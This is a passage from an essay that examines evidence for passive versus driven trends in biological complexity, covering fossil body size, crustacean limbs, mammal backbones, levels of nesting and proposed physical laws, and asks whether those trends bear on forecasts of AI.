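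In the small model this holds for the fair steps. Lineages that start at 10 end up at 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 in the proportions 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. With the biased steps the proportions are 1, 12, 54, 108 and 81, so the long tail is on the left. Most lineages have taken nearly as many upward steps as they could, and a few end up much lower. If lineages instead change at random times, so that many stay the same while a few take several steps, the same upward bias produces a right tail. The test therefore depends on how often lineages change as well as on the direction of change, and anyone using it has to make an assumption about how often they change.

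In fossil studies, agreement between these tests is therefore stronger evidence than any one result. Gould found the early results encouraging because McShea had detected no bias towards complexity in mammal backbones, but he admitted there were too few cases to generalise.

### Trends within trends

Whether a trend appears passive or driven can depend on the size of the group studied. *Evolutionary Trends* illustrates two cases, following later work by McShea. In one, every small group has a strong bias, upwards in some and downwards in others, so the large group containing them spreads out passively from a lower limit. In the other, each small group spreads passively upwards from its own lower limit, but successive groups have higher limits, so the minimum for the large group rises as it would in a driven trend. In both cases, a biologist would be wrong to infer the trend in the large group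 from that in a small one, or the reverse.

Wang (2001), in *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends*, responded by splitting the skew of a large group into three components instead of classifying the whole trend as passive or driven. The first comes from how the averages of the smaller groups are arranged, the second from skew inside those groups, and the third from differences in how widely they are spread. Suppose one group has three species, all with a complexity of 4, and another has species at 3, 6 and 9. Neither group is skewed, and the two averages can't be skewed either. Together, the six species still have a right tail, because the group with the higher average is also more varied. Wang regards this as a further type of passive trend, one that doesn't require a lower limit on complexity.

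A trend can also arise because some groups branch more than others. Suppose ten lineages start at 4 and ten at 6, so the mean is 5. At each step, every lineage at 6 splits in two, those at 4 do not split, and no lineage changes its value. After two steps there are ten lineages at 4 and forty at 6, and the mean is 5.6. Neither model above covers this case, since there is no wall and no descendant differs from its ancestor. Faster extinction among the simpler lineages would also raise the mean. *Evolutionary Trends* describes a related process in which new species tend to differ from their parents in one direction, perhaps because increases are useful or because decreases are hard to achieve.

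In his 1988 address, Gould attributed large trends mostly to this sorting among species, and little to competition among the organisms within them. If he was right, complexity might not be the trait that drives the trend. For example, a group may branch often because its populations are easily isolated from one another, and if its members also happen to be complex, average complexity will rise with the number of species. Complexity would then have increased only as a by-product of another trait, whereas Wright's cooperating genes and Kurzweil's feedback between stages both require it to have caused its own increase in some way.

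### What a driven trend leaves open

Even if the tests do show a bias, its cause would be hard to find. Larger animals may catch more prey, escape more predators or keep warm more easily. Alternatively, animals' development may produce large variants more often than small ones. Any of these causes could leave the same series of fossils, because fossils preserve sizes and dates but rarely the reasons for them. Philosophers of science call such a question underdetermined, meaning that the available evidence fits more than one answer equally well. More fossils of the same sort would give better estimates of the trend's direction and speed but would not show its cause.

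The evidence can also leave open whether a bias has grown stronger or weaker, since a trend may speed up either because the bias has strengthened or because a limit has moved. If lineages with a constant upward bias have accumulated at an upper limit, their average will start to rise as soon as that limit is raised. Kurzweil's account, in which the products of each stage speed up the next, implies a strengthening bias. The build-up of oxygen, which Gould mentioned as a possible reason for the late arrival of animals, would have raised a limit. The dates on which new forms appeared could fit either explanation.

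This is a serious difficulty for the argument from life's history to AI, more so than for palaeontology. A palaeontologist can report that a trend is driven before finding its cause, but anyone extending the trend to machines has to know the cause to tell whether it acts on them.

### Switching natural selection off

*Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (Yaeger, Griffith and Sporns, 2008) compares runs of Polyworld, a simulated ecosystem built by Yaeger, with and without natural selection. Nobody can make this comparison for the real history of life. Polyworld's simulated organisms, called agents, move around, eat, mate and fight. An artificial neural network controls each agent, and the agent's genes determine how the network is wired.

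They measured the complexity of the activity in these networks, not the number of parts or levels. Their measure uses entropy, the quantity H from Shannon's formula:

C = H(X) − Σ H(xᵢ | X − xᵢ)

H(X) is the entropy of the whole network. The sum adds up the uncertainty left about each neuron after an observer learns the states of all the others. Two neurons that switch on and off at random and independently, each on half the time, have C = 0, because neither carries information about the other. If one always copies the other, C is 1 bit. If two are independent and a third is on exactly when those two differ, any two of them determine the third, and C is 2 bits. The measure is therefore high when neurons depend on one another without all doing the same thing.

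The experiment consisted of ten pairs of runs, each lasting 30,000 time steps, or about 400 generations. In the first run of each pair, agents lived, bred and died according to how well they coped, and the computer recorded the time of every birth and death. The second run had the same starting point and the same timing of births and deaths, but the computer picked two parents at random for each birth and killed one agent at random for each death. Population size was therefore always the same in both runs, and the amount of mutation was comparable, but in the second run an agent's behaviour did not affect its survival or reproduction.

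Complexity rose faster with selection than without it for about the first 4,000 steps, then levelled off in the runs with selection. The runs without selection caught up by about step 7,000 and were significantly more complex from about step 8,000 to the end, with a final average of roughly 0.33 against 0.275. Selection raised complexity while that helped the agents survive, then mostly kept it stable, because most changes to a working brain made it worse. In three of the ten runs with selection, complexity jumped again after step 20,000, apparently when agents found a better way of living.

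Agents in the random runs reached higher complexity without becoming better at anything. Yaeger found that agents under selection had spread out efficiently over the patches of food by about step 4,000, while those in the random runs never did. He and his colleagues also bred agents directly for a high C. This raised the average to about 0.9, but many of the agents spent their lives turning in tight circles, ignoring the food.

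Some features of the result come from the set-up. The agents began with nearly the simplest brains the program allowed and would have died out without evolving, so some early rise in complexity under selection was to be expected. The random runs levelled off because their genes had become evenly mixed between on and off, which is a limit of the program. Each run followed something like one species in one simple environment, so it could not include the branching and extinction of large groups.

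Even so, the experiment shows that selection can drive complexity upwards for a time, and that complexity can also rise without direction. Here the undirected rise went further. Yaeger and colleagues suggest that this partly reconciles Gould with the biologist Richard Dawkins, who had defended driven trends. Selection always affects a species' complexity, but it may raise, lower or maintain it. Added together over all of life, these effects could look random, as Gould thought. Yaeger suspects that new ways of making a living drive complexity upwards at the largest scale too, but he calls this conjecture. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, accepts that evolution has an arrow of complexity and interprets it as a passive trend.

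### What each model predicts next

The fair and biased models give fairly similar accounts of the past but different forecasts for any particular lineage. In the fair model, half of the lineages that have reached 5 after four steps will be at 6 after the next step and half at 4. In the biased model, three in four will be at 6. A long record of increases does not change the odds in either model, because each step is independent of those before it.

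If ten lineages are at 5 and each is equally likely to step up or down, the chance that at least one goes up is 99.9 per cent, so the maximum will almost certainly rise. In a passive trend, a forecaster can therefore be confident that some lineage will probably become more complex, but can't predict which one. The maximum could also fall if a mass extinction removed the most complex lineages.

The models also differ in pace. The fair model's mean is 8.5 after 100 steps and only about 16.5 after 400, so its rise slows as lineages get further from the wall. The biased model's mean rises by about half a unit per step for as long as the bias lasts. Neither model speeds up, so the acceleration that Kurzweil describes would need a growing bias or some other cause that is not in the models.

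McShea used primate intelligence as an example of prediction. He pointed out that if primates have become more intelligent over time, and forces favouring intelligence have acted on most of their lineages, whether clever or not, then our descendants should be more intelligent still, as people often assume. If those forces acted only on the least intelligent lineages, a species near the high end, such as ours, is as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

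## What fossils and living groups show

Few researchers have run these tests on complexity itself. Most have studied body size, which they can measure the same way in a clam, a crab and a whale. Biologists have also claimed since the nineteenth century that animal lineages tend to evolve towards larger bodies, a claim known as Cope's rule after the American palaeontologist Edward Cope.

### Body size

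Heim, Knope and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's Rule In The Evolution Of Marine Animals*, tested the rule that animal lineages tend to evolve toward larger body sizes, using 17,208 genera (groups of closely related species) from the past 542 million years. According to the Stanford News article *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds*, they relied heavily on photographs and drawings in a 50-volume catalogue of fossil invertebrates, and their sample holds nearly three-quarters of the marine genera in the fossil record. Mean volume has risen 150-fold since the Cambrian, which is a little over five times the length for animals of the same shape. The maximum volume rose more than 100,000-fold, while the minimum fell less than tenfold.

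Heim and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a passive spread from a small starting size could explain these figures. It began with the smaller species in each major group. At each step, every species could split, survive unchanged or die out, and each new species was somewhat larger or smaller than its parent. When size had no effect on survival, the simulated mean and maximum sizes did not match the rise in the fossil record, so they rejected neutral drift.

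Most of the rise in average size came from differences between classes, the rank that separates snails from clams, and the team did not conclude that most lineages had grown. Classes whose members were already large early in animal history gained more genera than classes of small animals, so the average rose by sorting, much as Gould had proposed. Jonathan Payne, whose laboratory did the work, told Stanford News that the team did not completely understand why the large classes did better. They suspected it was because bigger animals move faster, burrow deeper and catch larger prey. If they are right, large size itself helped these classes gain genera, and the increase was not a by-product of some other trait.

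Czekanski-Moir and Rundell (2020), in *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small*, object that the data leave out the smallest animals, which hardly ever fossilise. The neutral simulations allowed for a smallest present-day animal of about a millionth of a cubic millimetre, and the smallest gastrotrich, a microscopic aquatic animal, is only about seven times that volume. The simulation of Cope's rule predicted a minimum roughly a hundred times higher than the neutral one, yet at least five phyla (the major divisions of the animal kingdom) contain smaller species, so the neutral model predicts the minimum better. Czekanski-Moir and Rundell think the missing animals would have changed the study's conclusions. Including them would certainly lower the mean, but nobody knows whether it would flatten the mean's rise, since tiny animals may have been just as common in the Cambrian. It would not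 affect the increase in the maximum.

Results for single groups are mixed. Corals and dinosaurs seem to follow Cope's rule, while birds and insects do not. Baleen whales, which include the largest animals alive, changed in size for 30 million years in a pattern indistinguishable from a random walk, and became giants only in the last 5 million years.

In *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage-specific specializations*, Farina, Godoy and colleagues (2023) fitted 17 models of change to turtle body size and found no evidence of a directional trend with any of them. They collected shell lengths for 795 living and extinct kinds, from about 10 centimetres to more than 2.8 metres, and placed most of them on two alternative family trees. Four models applied one rule to the whole tree, such as a random walk with or without a constant push towards larger or smaller sizes. The other 13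 let the push change, either at up to three moments in time or on up to ten branches. The researchers estimated that the common ancestor of all turtles had a shell of about 40 centimetres, and that most of the major subgroups began at between 23 and 50 centimetres. Habitat mattered more, as freshwater turtles kept much the same spread of sizes through time while land and sea turtles varied more.

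*Ecological determinants of Cope's rule and its inverse* (Roy, Brännström and Dieckmann, 2024) uses a model to suggest why groups might differ. Its simulated species evolve in body size and in the kind of resource they use, and larger species eat smaller ones. When competition is weak and extinction rare, sizes rise until the community stabilizes. When extinction is more likely, the largest predators die out because their populations are small, the next largest evolve to replace them, and the cycle repeats. Strong competition reverses the cycle. New species arise from large ancestors and then shrink, and the smallest keep dying out. The simulations show that ordinary selection could produce any of these histories, but not which one a particular group went through.

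For life as a whole, Payne, Boyer and colleagues (2009), in *Two-phase increase in the maximum size of life over 3.5 billion years*, recorded the largest known fossil from each major interval of geological time. Their database has only 93 entries, but each one sets an upper limit on the size of many other fossils. For example, every other known ammonite is smaller than the largest one found. Maximum volume rose by about 16 orders of magnitude, or ten thousand trillion times. About three-quarters of that rise came in two jumps of roughly six orders each, which together took up about a fifth of life's history. The first came about 1.9 billion years ago with *Grypania*, an organism large enough to see without a microscope. The second ran from about 600 to 450 million years ago and ended with giant shelled relatives of the squid. Between the jumps, the maximum barely changed for about a billion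 years.

A random walk would not produce this pattern. If size spread by undirected steps, the maximum would grow roughly with the square root of time, so half of the rise would have come in the first quarter of life's history. Instead, the period before the first jump and the long pause after it together contributed only about one order of magnitude. The rest came from the two jumps and the later growth up to the giant sequoia. Payne and colleagues concluded that no single diffusion process could account for the record.

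Each jump depended on a new level of nesting, first the cell with a nucleus and then the body made of many such cells. The oldest definite fossil of a many-celled organism with nucleated cells, a red alga, is about 1.2 billion years old. The second jump began some 600 million years later, so the new level was not enough by itself. Both jumps fall close to the two main rises in atmospheric oxygen, and Payne and colleagues suggest that oxygen removed a limit on size. The first jump is dated less securely than the second, because some palaeontologists read the oldest *Grypania* fossils as bundles of microbial filaments, which could move that jump to as late as 1.6 billion years ago.

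Laboratory evidence complicates the oxygen explanation. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* reports an experiment in which simple many-celled organisms evolved for about 800 generations. Larger bodies evolved readily when the organisms could not use oxygen and when they had plenty of it, but intermediate levels limited their size. If early life responded the same way, the first modest rise in oxygen may have delayed large bodies instead of allowing them.

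The maximum has not risen everywhere since. According to *Gigantism and Its Implications for the History of Life*, the heaviest known plant-eater on land, the Cretaceous dinosaur *Argentinosaurus*, weighed about 90 tonnes. The largest land mammal after the dinosaurs weighed 15 to 20 tonnes.

Size is only an indirect measure of complexity. A bigger body has room for more kinds of cell, and the two jumps show that organisms cannot reach some sizes without an extra level of nesting. But the red algae had that level for hundreds of millions of years before anything large evolved, and the roughly 30-fold increase in volume from the largest Ordovician cephalopods to the blue whale added no level. A trend in size is therefore weak evidence that complexity has risen, and even weaker evidence about what caused any rise.

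### Kinds of parts

The best evidence for a driven trend in complexity comes from crustaceans, the group that includes crabs, shrimps and barnacles. They have a series of paired limbs, which may all be alike or specialized as claws, walking legs, paddles and mouthparts. Adamowicz, Purvis and Wills (2008), in *Increasing morphological complexity in multiple parallel lineages of the Crustacea*, measured how much the limbs differed from one another in 66 orders of free-living crustaceans with a fossil record, and found that these differences clearly increased over time.

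To find out whether separate lineages had become more complex or the simpler ones had merely died out, Adamowicz and colleagues matched 12 extinct groups from the Palaeozoic, which ended about 252 million years ago, with related groups alive now. The living group was more complex in 10 or 11 of the 12 pairs, depending on which of five indices they used. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 10 or more increases out of 12 would occur about 2 per cent of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3 per cent. New groups also tended to have more kinds of limb than the average crustacean of their day, while groups that went extinct had more limbs of the same kind. The researchers called the trend "probably driven".

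If the limbs of the Palaeozoic groups were nearly all alike, those groups started close to the lower limit, and the study's comparison overstates the bias. The sample of fossil orders also covers only free-living animals, so it leaves out parasites such as *Sacculina*, whose adults have no limbs. Science 2.0's *Increased complexity is this the first rule of evolution* quotes Adamowicz's own caution that the results apply to animals with bodies made of repeated units, and that bacteria, which are very simple, remain among the most successful living things.

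The mammal backbone is another series of repeated units, and there the evidence favours a different mechanism. McShea had found no consistent increase within the mammals. Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, looked further back, studying 15 fossil relatives of mammals from before the group arose and 35 living species. They measured how much the vertebrae in each column varied in shape, and how neatly that variation fell into distinct regions. They then compared seven models of how these measures had changed. One was a random walk, and another added a steady upward push. Most of the others included an optimum, a value towards which selection pulls a lineage, and some of these let the optimum shift at particular points on the family tree.

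They scored the models with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and lower scores are better. The best-scoring model for complexity, at −105.6, had two shifts, one at the cynodonts, the group of near-mammals from which mammals evolved, and one at the branch of placental mammals that includes rodents, bats and primates. The random walk scored 80 points worse and the steady push 85 points worse, which are very large gaps on this scale. The runner-up, with a single optimum, was less than six points behind, so the evidence for exactly two shifts is weaker than the evidence against a random walk or a steady push. Fifteen fossil columns are also a small sample, although complete ones are rare.

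In the best-supported model, a lineage below its optimum is pushed upwards only until it reaches that optimum. The estimated optima lay inside the range of values that real animals show, and lineages reached them quickly. So the rise in backbone complexity was driven for a while, but it gives no reason to expect a further rise. Jones and colleagues suggest that the cynodonts' greater capacity for sustained activity set off the first shift, since vertebral complexity is correlated with metabolic rate in living mammals. One measure, irregularity (the difference between neighbouring vertebrae), fell at the first shift.

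Li and colleagues used their much larger sample of 1,136 living mammal species and counted the vertebrae in each region of the backbone instead of measuring shapes. By their index, a longer backbone is not always more complex. The southern long-nosed armadillo has 21 vertebrae above the pelvis, with 7 in the neck, 9 in the chest and 5 in the lower back, and scores 0.917 (in natural logarithms). Hoffmann's two-toed sloth has 32, split 6, 23 and 3, but scores only 0.674 because most of its vertebrae are of one kind.

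They estimated ancestral values from living species alone and found that increases along the branches of the mammal tree significantly outnumbered decreases and were larger on average. Branches that began with high complexity tended to gain the most. That looks like a driven trend, but when they split the skew of the whole distribution by Wang's method, only a quarter to a third of it came from skew inside the major groups, where a driven trend should appear. Most of the rest came from some groups being more varied than others. They concluded that passive processes were mainly responsible, with a driven component. Adding fossils to the estimates, as Jones and colleagues did, might change the balance.

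### Levels of nesting

Nesting shows the clearest rise of any measure of complexity. McShea (2001), in *The hierarchical structure of organisms*, divided each level of nesting into sublevels according to how unified the whole had become, and dated the first fossil of each. This gave more detail than the three steps from bacteria to colonies. The maximum level of nesting rose from the Archaean, which ended 2.5 billion years ago, into the early part of the present aeon, which began about 540 million years ago. On one of two readings of the fossils, almost every sublevel appeared in order.

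The gaps between steps may also have shortened as the levels rose. This is the closest biological evidence to the acceleration that Kurzweil describes. McShea called the shortening tentative until someone had studied the biases of the fossil record. One obvious bias is that older rocks are scarcer and their fossils poorer, so palaeontologists may miss early steps or date them too late. The rise in the maximum level also stops hundreds of millions of years ago. Extending it to people and machines requires counting human society as a level above coral colonies.

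Three large steps are too few to test whether the rise was driven. Even if increases and decreases were equally likely, three changes would all be increases one time in eight. Marcot and McShea (2007), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, studied smaller changes, which are common enough to count. The conference abstract *Phylogenetic Tests of Directional Bias in Hierarchical Evolution* gives two many-celled green algae as an example. All the cells of *Gonium* are identical, while *Volvox* has two types and so is more of a unit.

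Marcot and McShea gathered published family trees for groups across the tree of life in which such changes had occurred, and used two statistical methods to estimate the rates of increase and decrease. In most cases they could not reject equal rates, and in several groups decreases were more common. They concluded that nested complexity has no strong tendency to increase. A failure to reject equal rates could also mean that the trees were too small to reveal a modest bias, so the study rules out a strong, general drive but not a weak one. Their conclusion also assumes that small changes in unity work in the same way as the rare founding of a new level. If the first nucleated cell arose through some unusual accident, counts of changes among algae provide little evidence about it.

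### The range of shapes

Another way to look for a drive is to ask which possible forms have not evolved. Dera, Nardin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, compared 839 living species, from bacteria to trees, with 15,389 artificial shapes that they drew or generated from a formula. They reduced each organism to a flat silhouette and then to a skeleton of lines, like a stick figure. They took two numbers from each of these.

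The first number, the fractal dimension, measures how densely a shape fills space. A computer lays a grid over the shape, counts the boxes that the shape touches, and repeats the count with finer grids. If the boxes become three times narrower, a straight line touches three times as many of them and a filled square nine times as many. The dimension is the logarithm of the factor by which the count grows, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the boxes narrow. This gives 1 for the line, 2 for the square, and about 1.46 for a branching shape that touches five times as many boxes. The second number, lacunarity, is higher when a shape is dense in some places and sparse in others.

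Living species took up about 0.04% of the space that the artificial shapes covered, with an uncertainty as large as the estimate. They fill most of the region between threads, round blobs and densely branched forms. The most uneven shapes, such as a small solid body trailing very long, thin and sparse appendages, are missing. Certain single-celled organisms with mineral skeletons and long, fine projections come closest to these shapes, followed by some arthropods and sea urchins.

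The exact fraction depends on which artificial shapes the team chose to make. They think the true space of possibilities is larger, which would make life's share even smaller. Whether the empty region is also the most complex depends on the definition of complexity. By Shannon's measure alone, a dense, irregular mat of bacteria would rank higher. Dera and colleagues prefer a measure that peaks between order and disorder, which ranks the uneven shapes highest.

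The variety of shapes did not rise steadily with each level of nesting. It increased from bacteria to single-celled organisms with nuclei, then decreased in many-celled organisms. It also decreased from solitary to colonial life in both bacteria and animals. Dera and colleagues think cells or individuals that must hold together and cooperate are less free to take odd shapes.

They explain the empty region partly by physics, since long and very thin appendages break or leave no room for the machinery inside, and partly by a bias in mutation. Simple forms need fewer developmental instructions, and many different sets of genes can produce them, so they arise more often by random mutation. In models of how leaves and teeth develop, random mutation tends to simplify a form that is already complex. This is close to the bias towards simplicity that Gould suspected, which would make complex forms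 rarer without preventing the maximum from rising. The sample contains no fossils, so it can't show whether the bias has governed the history of life or how selection has worked against it.

### Loss

Animal lineages have often become simpler. Tapeworms have lost their guts, though they have gained a new organ for gripping the host's intestine. Clams and their relatives, about 9,200 living species, have no heads but almost certainly descend from animals that did. Dicyemids, parasites of octopuses and squid, are related to snails and earthworms but have no nerves and can have fewer than 40 cells. The larvae of some of the smallest wasps have no heart. Czekanski-Moir and Rundell, who collected these cases for biology teachers, also include contagious cancers, which spread between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between clams. Such a tumour is a lineage of animal cells that no longer builds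 an animal, so it has nearly lost a level of nesting.

They cite a 2016 review by O'Malley and colleagues for the point that a simplified body does not make an organism less evolved. A tapeworm has had as long to evolve as a primate, and its lack of a gut is an adaptation to living where food arrives already digested.

Genomes shrink as well. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside the cells of aphids, has about 600 genes, while its free-living relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000. Human mitochondria also descend from a free-living bacterium, and their DNA has only 37 genes. In that case the loss accompanied a step up in nesting, since the bacterium became part of the cell with a nucleus. A gain at one level can come with a loss at the level below, which fits McShea's finding that cells inside animals have fewer parts than free-living cells.

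Czekanski-Moir and Rundell go further and argue that loss and miniaturisation are at least as frequent among animals as their opposites. Their examples show that loss is widespread, but not how often it happens compared with gain. A driven trend can include many losses, so only counts of changes in both directions can reveal a bias. The few counts that exist give mixed results. They lean towards increases for crustacean limbs and mammal backbones, but are close to even for nesting.

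| Measure | Group | Trend found | Mechanism favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum size | All life, 3.5 billion years (Payne and colleagues) | Up 16 orders of magnitude, mostly in two jumps | New levels of nesting, then more oxygen; not a single diffusion |
| Size | 17,208 marine animal genera (Heim and colleagues) | Mean up 150-fold | Sorting: classes of large animals diversified more |
| Size | 795 kinds of turtle (Farina and colleagues) | None | Changes specific to groups and habitats |
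| Kinds of limb | 66 crustacean orders (Adamowicz and colleagues) | Up in 10 or 11 of 12 matched pairs | Probably driven |
| Differences among vertebrae | 15 fossil relatives of mammals, 35 living mammals (Jones and colleagues) | Up on most measures, irregularity down | Steps towards new optima |
| Numbers of vertebrae by region | 1,136 living mammals (Li and colleagues) | More increases than decreases | Mainly passive, partly driven |
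| Maximum nesting | All life (McShea) | Up until early in the present aeon | Not tested |
| Small changes in nesting | Groups across the tree of life (Marcot and McShea) | Mostly no bias, some downwards | No strong drive |
| Geometry of the body | 839 living species (Dera and colleagues) | Not measured over time; the most uneven shapes are missing | Physical limits and a bias towards simple forms |

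## Proposed causes of rising complexity, and whether they apply to technology

Crustacean limbs and early mammal backbones give some evidence of a bias towards complexity, but that bias helps forecast AI only if its cause also acts on machines. Some causes clearly would not, such as the rise in oxygen that Payne and colleagues suggest let animals grow large. If they are right, the jump in maximum size about 600 million years ago has no bearing on computers. Biologists and physicists have proposed other causes that would apply more widely, from natural selection to laws that would cover stars as well as animals.

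### Arms races and division of labour

An arms race is the most familiar way for selection to increase complexity. When one species evolves a better attack, selection favours a better defence in its victims, which then favours a better attack. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of viruses and cells, which have been in conflict for billions of years. Many bacteria have enzymes that cut up viral DNA, and some viruses have proteins that disable those enzymes.

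A defence need not make an organism more complex, though. Bacteria often become resistant to a virus by losing the surface molecule the virus attaches to. Selection also adapts organisms only to their own surroundings, and simpler organisms may do better in a host's gut.

Turney, in *A Simple Model of Unbounded Evolutionary Versatility*, showed how such a local process could still produce a general trend. Each organism in his program is a string of 0s and 1s, and its fitness is the number of digits that match a target string. Mutation can flip digits or make the string longer or shorter, and the string also encodes its own mutation rate. After every 100 births, each digit of the target flips with a probability of 0.2. The strings could grow without limit while the target kept changing, but they stopped growing when it stayed fixed. The model also implies that evolution speeds up, which few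 other biological models do, and so it offers some parallel to Kurzweil's acceleration. But a longer string always has more chances to match the target, and the model leaves out the energy and materials needed to build and maintain an extra organ.

Ekstig (2014), in *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans*, argues that selection explains both the rise in complexity and the many species that stay simple. Most species face competitors that are slightly more complex and slightly less complex, which keeps them at their current level, so large increases happen only among the most complex species. One of his examples of rising complexity is the heart, which has chambers in a row in primitive fish and four separate chambers in crocodiles. His account is hard to test because he does not measure complexity, and it would fit equally well if a species became more complex,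 stayed the same or became slightly simpler. He also concludes that humans are the most complex species because they evolved last, but many species are younger than ours, including hundreds of cichlid fish species that evolved in Lake Victoria within roughly the past 15,000 years.

Selection may also favour complexity in large bodies because size makes specialised cells worthwhile, an idea that the biologist John Tyler Bonner defended for decades. The green algae *Gonium* and *Volvox* are examples. Their cells swim by beating whip-like flagella, but a cell can't swim the whole time it is dividing because it needs some of the same internal structures for both. A *Gonium* colony of 16 cells can stop swimming for a short time. A large *Volvox* has thousands of cells and takes much longer to produce its young, so it would sink out of the light if every cell stopped swimming to divide. Only a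 few of its cells therefore reproduce, and the rest keep swimming.

This mechanism raises complexity only where bodies have grown, and many groups, such as turtles, show no trend in size. It also seems to weaken in large animals, since an elephant has nearly the same cell types as a mouse.

Both mechanisms operate in human affairs. Guns and armour improved in response to each other for centuries. Adam Smith explained in 1776 that a larger market allows more specialisation, and described a pin workshop where ten men divided about eighteen steps among themselves. AI companies also compete, and they divide work among models. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that one AI system may combine dozens of specialised models.

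But anyone can observe this competition directly, so viruses and algae add little evidence that it exists and none about how long it will last. Specialisation alone would favour a collection of narrow machines over one that matches people at everything.

### Change without selection

According to McShea and Brandon's zero-force evolutionary law, parts that start out alike drift apart as each varies a little from one generation to the next, unless selection or the way bodies develop keeps them alike. McShea thinks this tendency acts in every lineage and at every level, from molecules to species, even where stronger forces hide it.

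Suppose two vertebrae are each 10 millimetres long, and at each step each one independently lengthens or shortens by 1 millimetre with equal chances. After one step, half of such pairs differ by 2 millimetres and half are still equal, so the average difference is 1 millimetre. After four steps it is about 2.2. Identical parts can only become less alike, so at first the effect resembles Gould's wall. If the vertebrae already differ by 20 millimetres, the difference is as likely to shrink as to grow, and its average stays at 20.

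The average *squared* difference does keep rising, by 2 at every step, because widening the gap from 20 to 22 raises the square more than narrowing it to 18 lowers it. How a biologist measures difference therefore partly determines whether the law describes a lasting bias or only a drift away from an unusually uniform start.

Laboratory fruit flies offer a biological test of the law, because mutant stocks are sheltered from most of the selection that acts in the wild. Leonore Fleming and McShea reported in 2013 that mutant flies had more complex bodies than normal flies, judging by the types, shapes and colours of their parts. Parts whose development is only weakly constrained were more complex than strongly constrained ones, as the law predicts. However, geneticists tend to keep odd-looking mutants, which may favour flies with extra or mismatched parts.

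A more basic objection, which Ekstig reports from a book edited by Charles Lineweaver, Paul Davies and Michael Ruse, is that variation without selection only increases disorder. The parts of an abandoned car also grow more different from one another as they rust. McShea's definition treats a wrecked car as being as complex as a working one, so the objection does not affect it. But the objection weakens any use of the law to support a forecast about AI, because such a forecast concerns what machines can do.

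Constructive neutral evolution, which the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out in 1999, explains how parts can come to depend on one another without any benefit. Suppose a protein works alone and a second protein happens to stick to it. A mutation that would once have disabled the first protein may now be harmless, because the second holds it in shape. If the mutation spreads by chance, the organism needs both proteins. More such mutations can follow, and the organism can do without the second protein again only if all of them are reversed. That is much less likely than further mutations accumulating, so the dependence tends to grow.

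One example is a pump that cells use to make some of their compartments acidic. Part of the pump is a ring built from two kinds of protein in animals and three in fungi. Yeast needs all three. In 2012 Gregory Finnigan, Joseph Thornton and colleagues inferred the sequences of the ancestral proteins from those of living species, made the proteins and tested them in yeast. One ancestral protein could do the work of two of the modern ones. Its gene had been copied by accident, and each copy had then lost the ability to fit at some positions that the other could still fill, so the ring came to need both. The researchers found that single mutations could cause such losses.

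The mechanism works best in small populations, where chance can spread a slightly harmful change before selection removes it. It explains some elaborate machinery inside cells well, but it is much less clear that it could explain a limb or a brain.

Old software also accumulates dependencies that nobody planned and nobody dares to remove. But programmers can start again from scratch, which no lineage can do, and tangled dependencies usually make a program harder to improve. Drift is rare in digital technology, because computers copy files almost perfectly and factories reject parts that depart from the standard. Both processes could explain much of life's complexity without giving any reason to expect more capable machines.

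### Energy, information and entropy

A law that covered all complex systems would also apply to technology. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2015), in *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, ranks systems by energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. He prefers this measure to genome size and counts of cell types because energy is clearly defined and physicists can measure it in any system.

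The Sun emits 4 × 10³³ ergs per second (an erg is a ten-millionth of a joule) and has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so it emits 2 ergs per second per gram. The equivalent figure is about 20,000 for a 65-kilogram adult who eats 2,800 kilocalories a day, and about 500,000 for human society, which uses about 19 trillion watts. The table's range for plants and animals comes from Chaisson's *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014).

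| System | Energy rate density (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants and animals | 1,000 to 100,000, with plants near the lower end |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Cars, computers and aircraft | up to about 5,000,000 |

These systems appeared in roughly this order, but the numbers depend on what counts as part of the system. Chaisson's figure for society implies a mass of about 52 kilograms per person, so he divided the whole economy's energy use by the mass of its people alone. Buildings, roads and machines use much of that energy. In 2020 Emily Elhacham, Ron Milo and colleagues estimated that human-made objects weigh about a trillion tonnes. Including that mass would lower society's score to under 200, below a plant's.

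The measure also gives odd results for single objects. A half-kilogram hair dryer that draws 1,500 watts scores about 1,500 times higher than a person, and a mouse scores higher than an elephant. If an engineer redesigns a chip to do the same work on half the power, its complexity score halves.

Chaisson does not claim that anything must move up this scale. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he calls the path that led to humans "aimless" and "meandering", and he finds no direction or purpose in the data. His proposed mechanism is that systems tend to survive if they use an optimum amount of energy, which can be well below the maximum.

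The team of the astrobiologist Michael Wong and the mineralogist Robert Hazen proposes a law based on information. It covers any system in which many components can combine in many ways, new combinations keep arising, and some of them last better than others. The team includes the chemical elements made in stars and the minerals of the Earth as well as living things. If such a system undergoes selection for some function, its functional information will increase. The formula is:

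I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

Here x is a function, such as binding to a particular molecule, and Eₓ measures how well something performs it. F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible combinations that perform it at least that well. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strands of ten letters. If 1,024 of these bind the molecule at least as well as a given strand does, F is 1/1,024 and the strand's functional information is 10 bits. If no other strand binds as well, its functional information is 20 bits, the maximum.

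The biologist Jack Szostak introduced the measure, called functional information, in 2003. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025), he made many RNA strands, kept those that bound a chosen target, mutated them and repeated the process. The functional information of the best binders rose towards its theoretical maximum.

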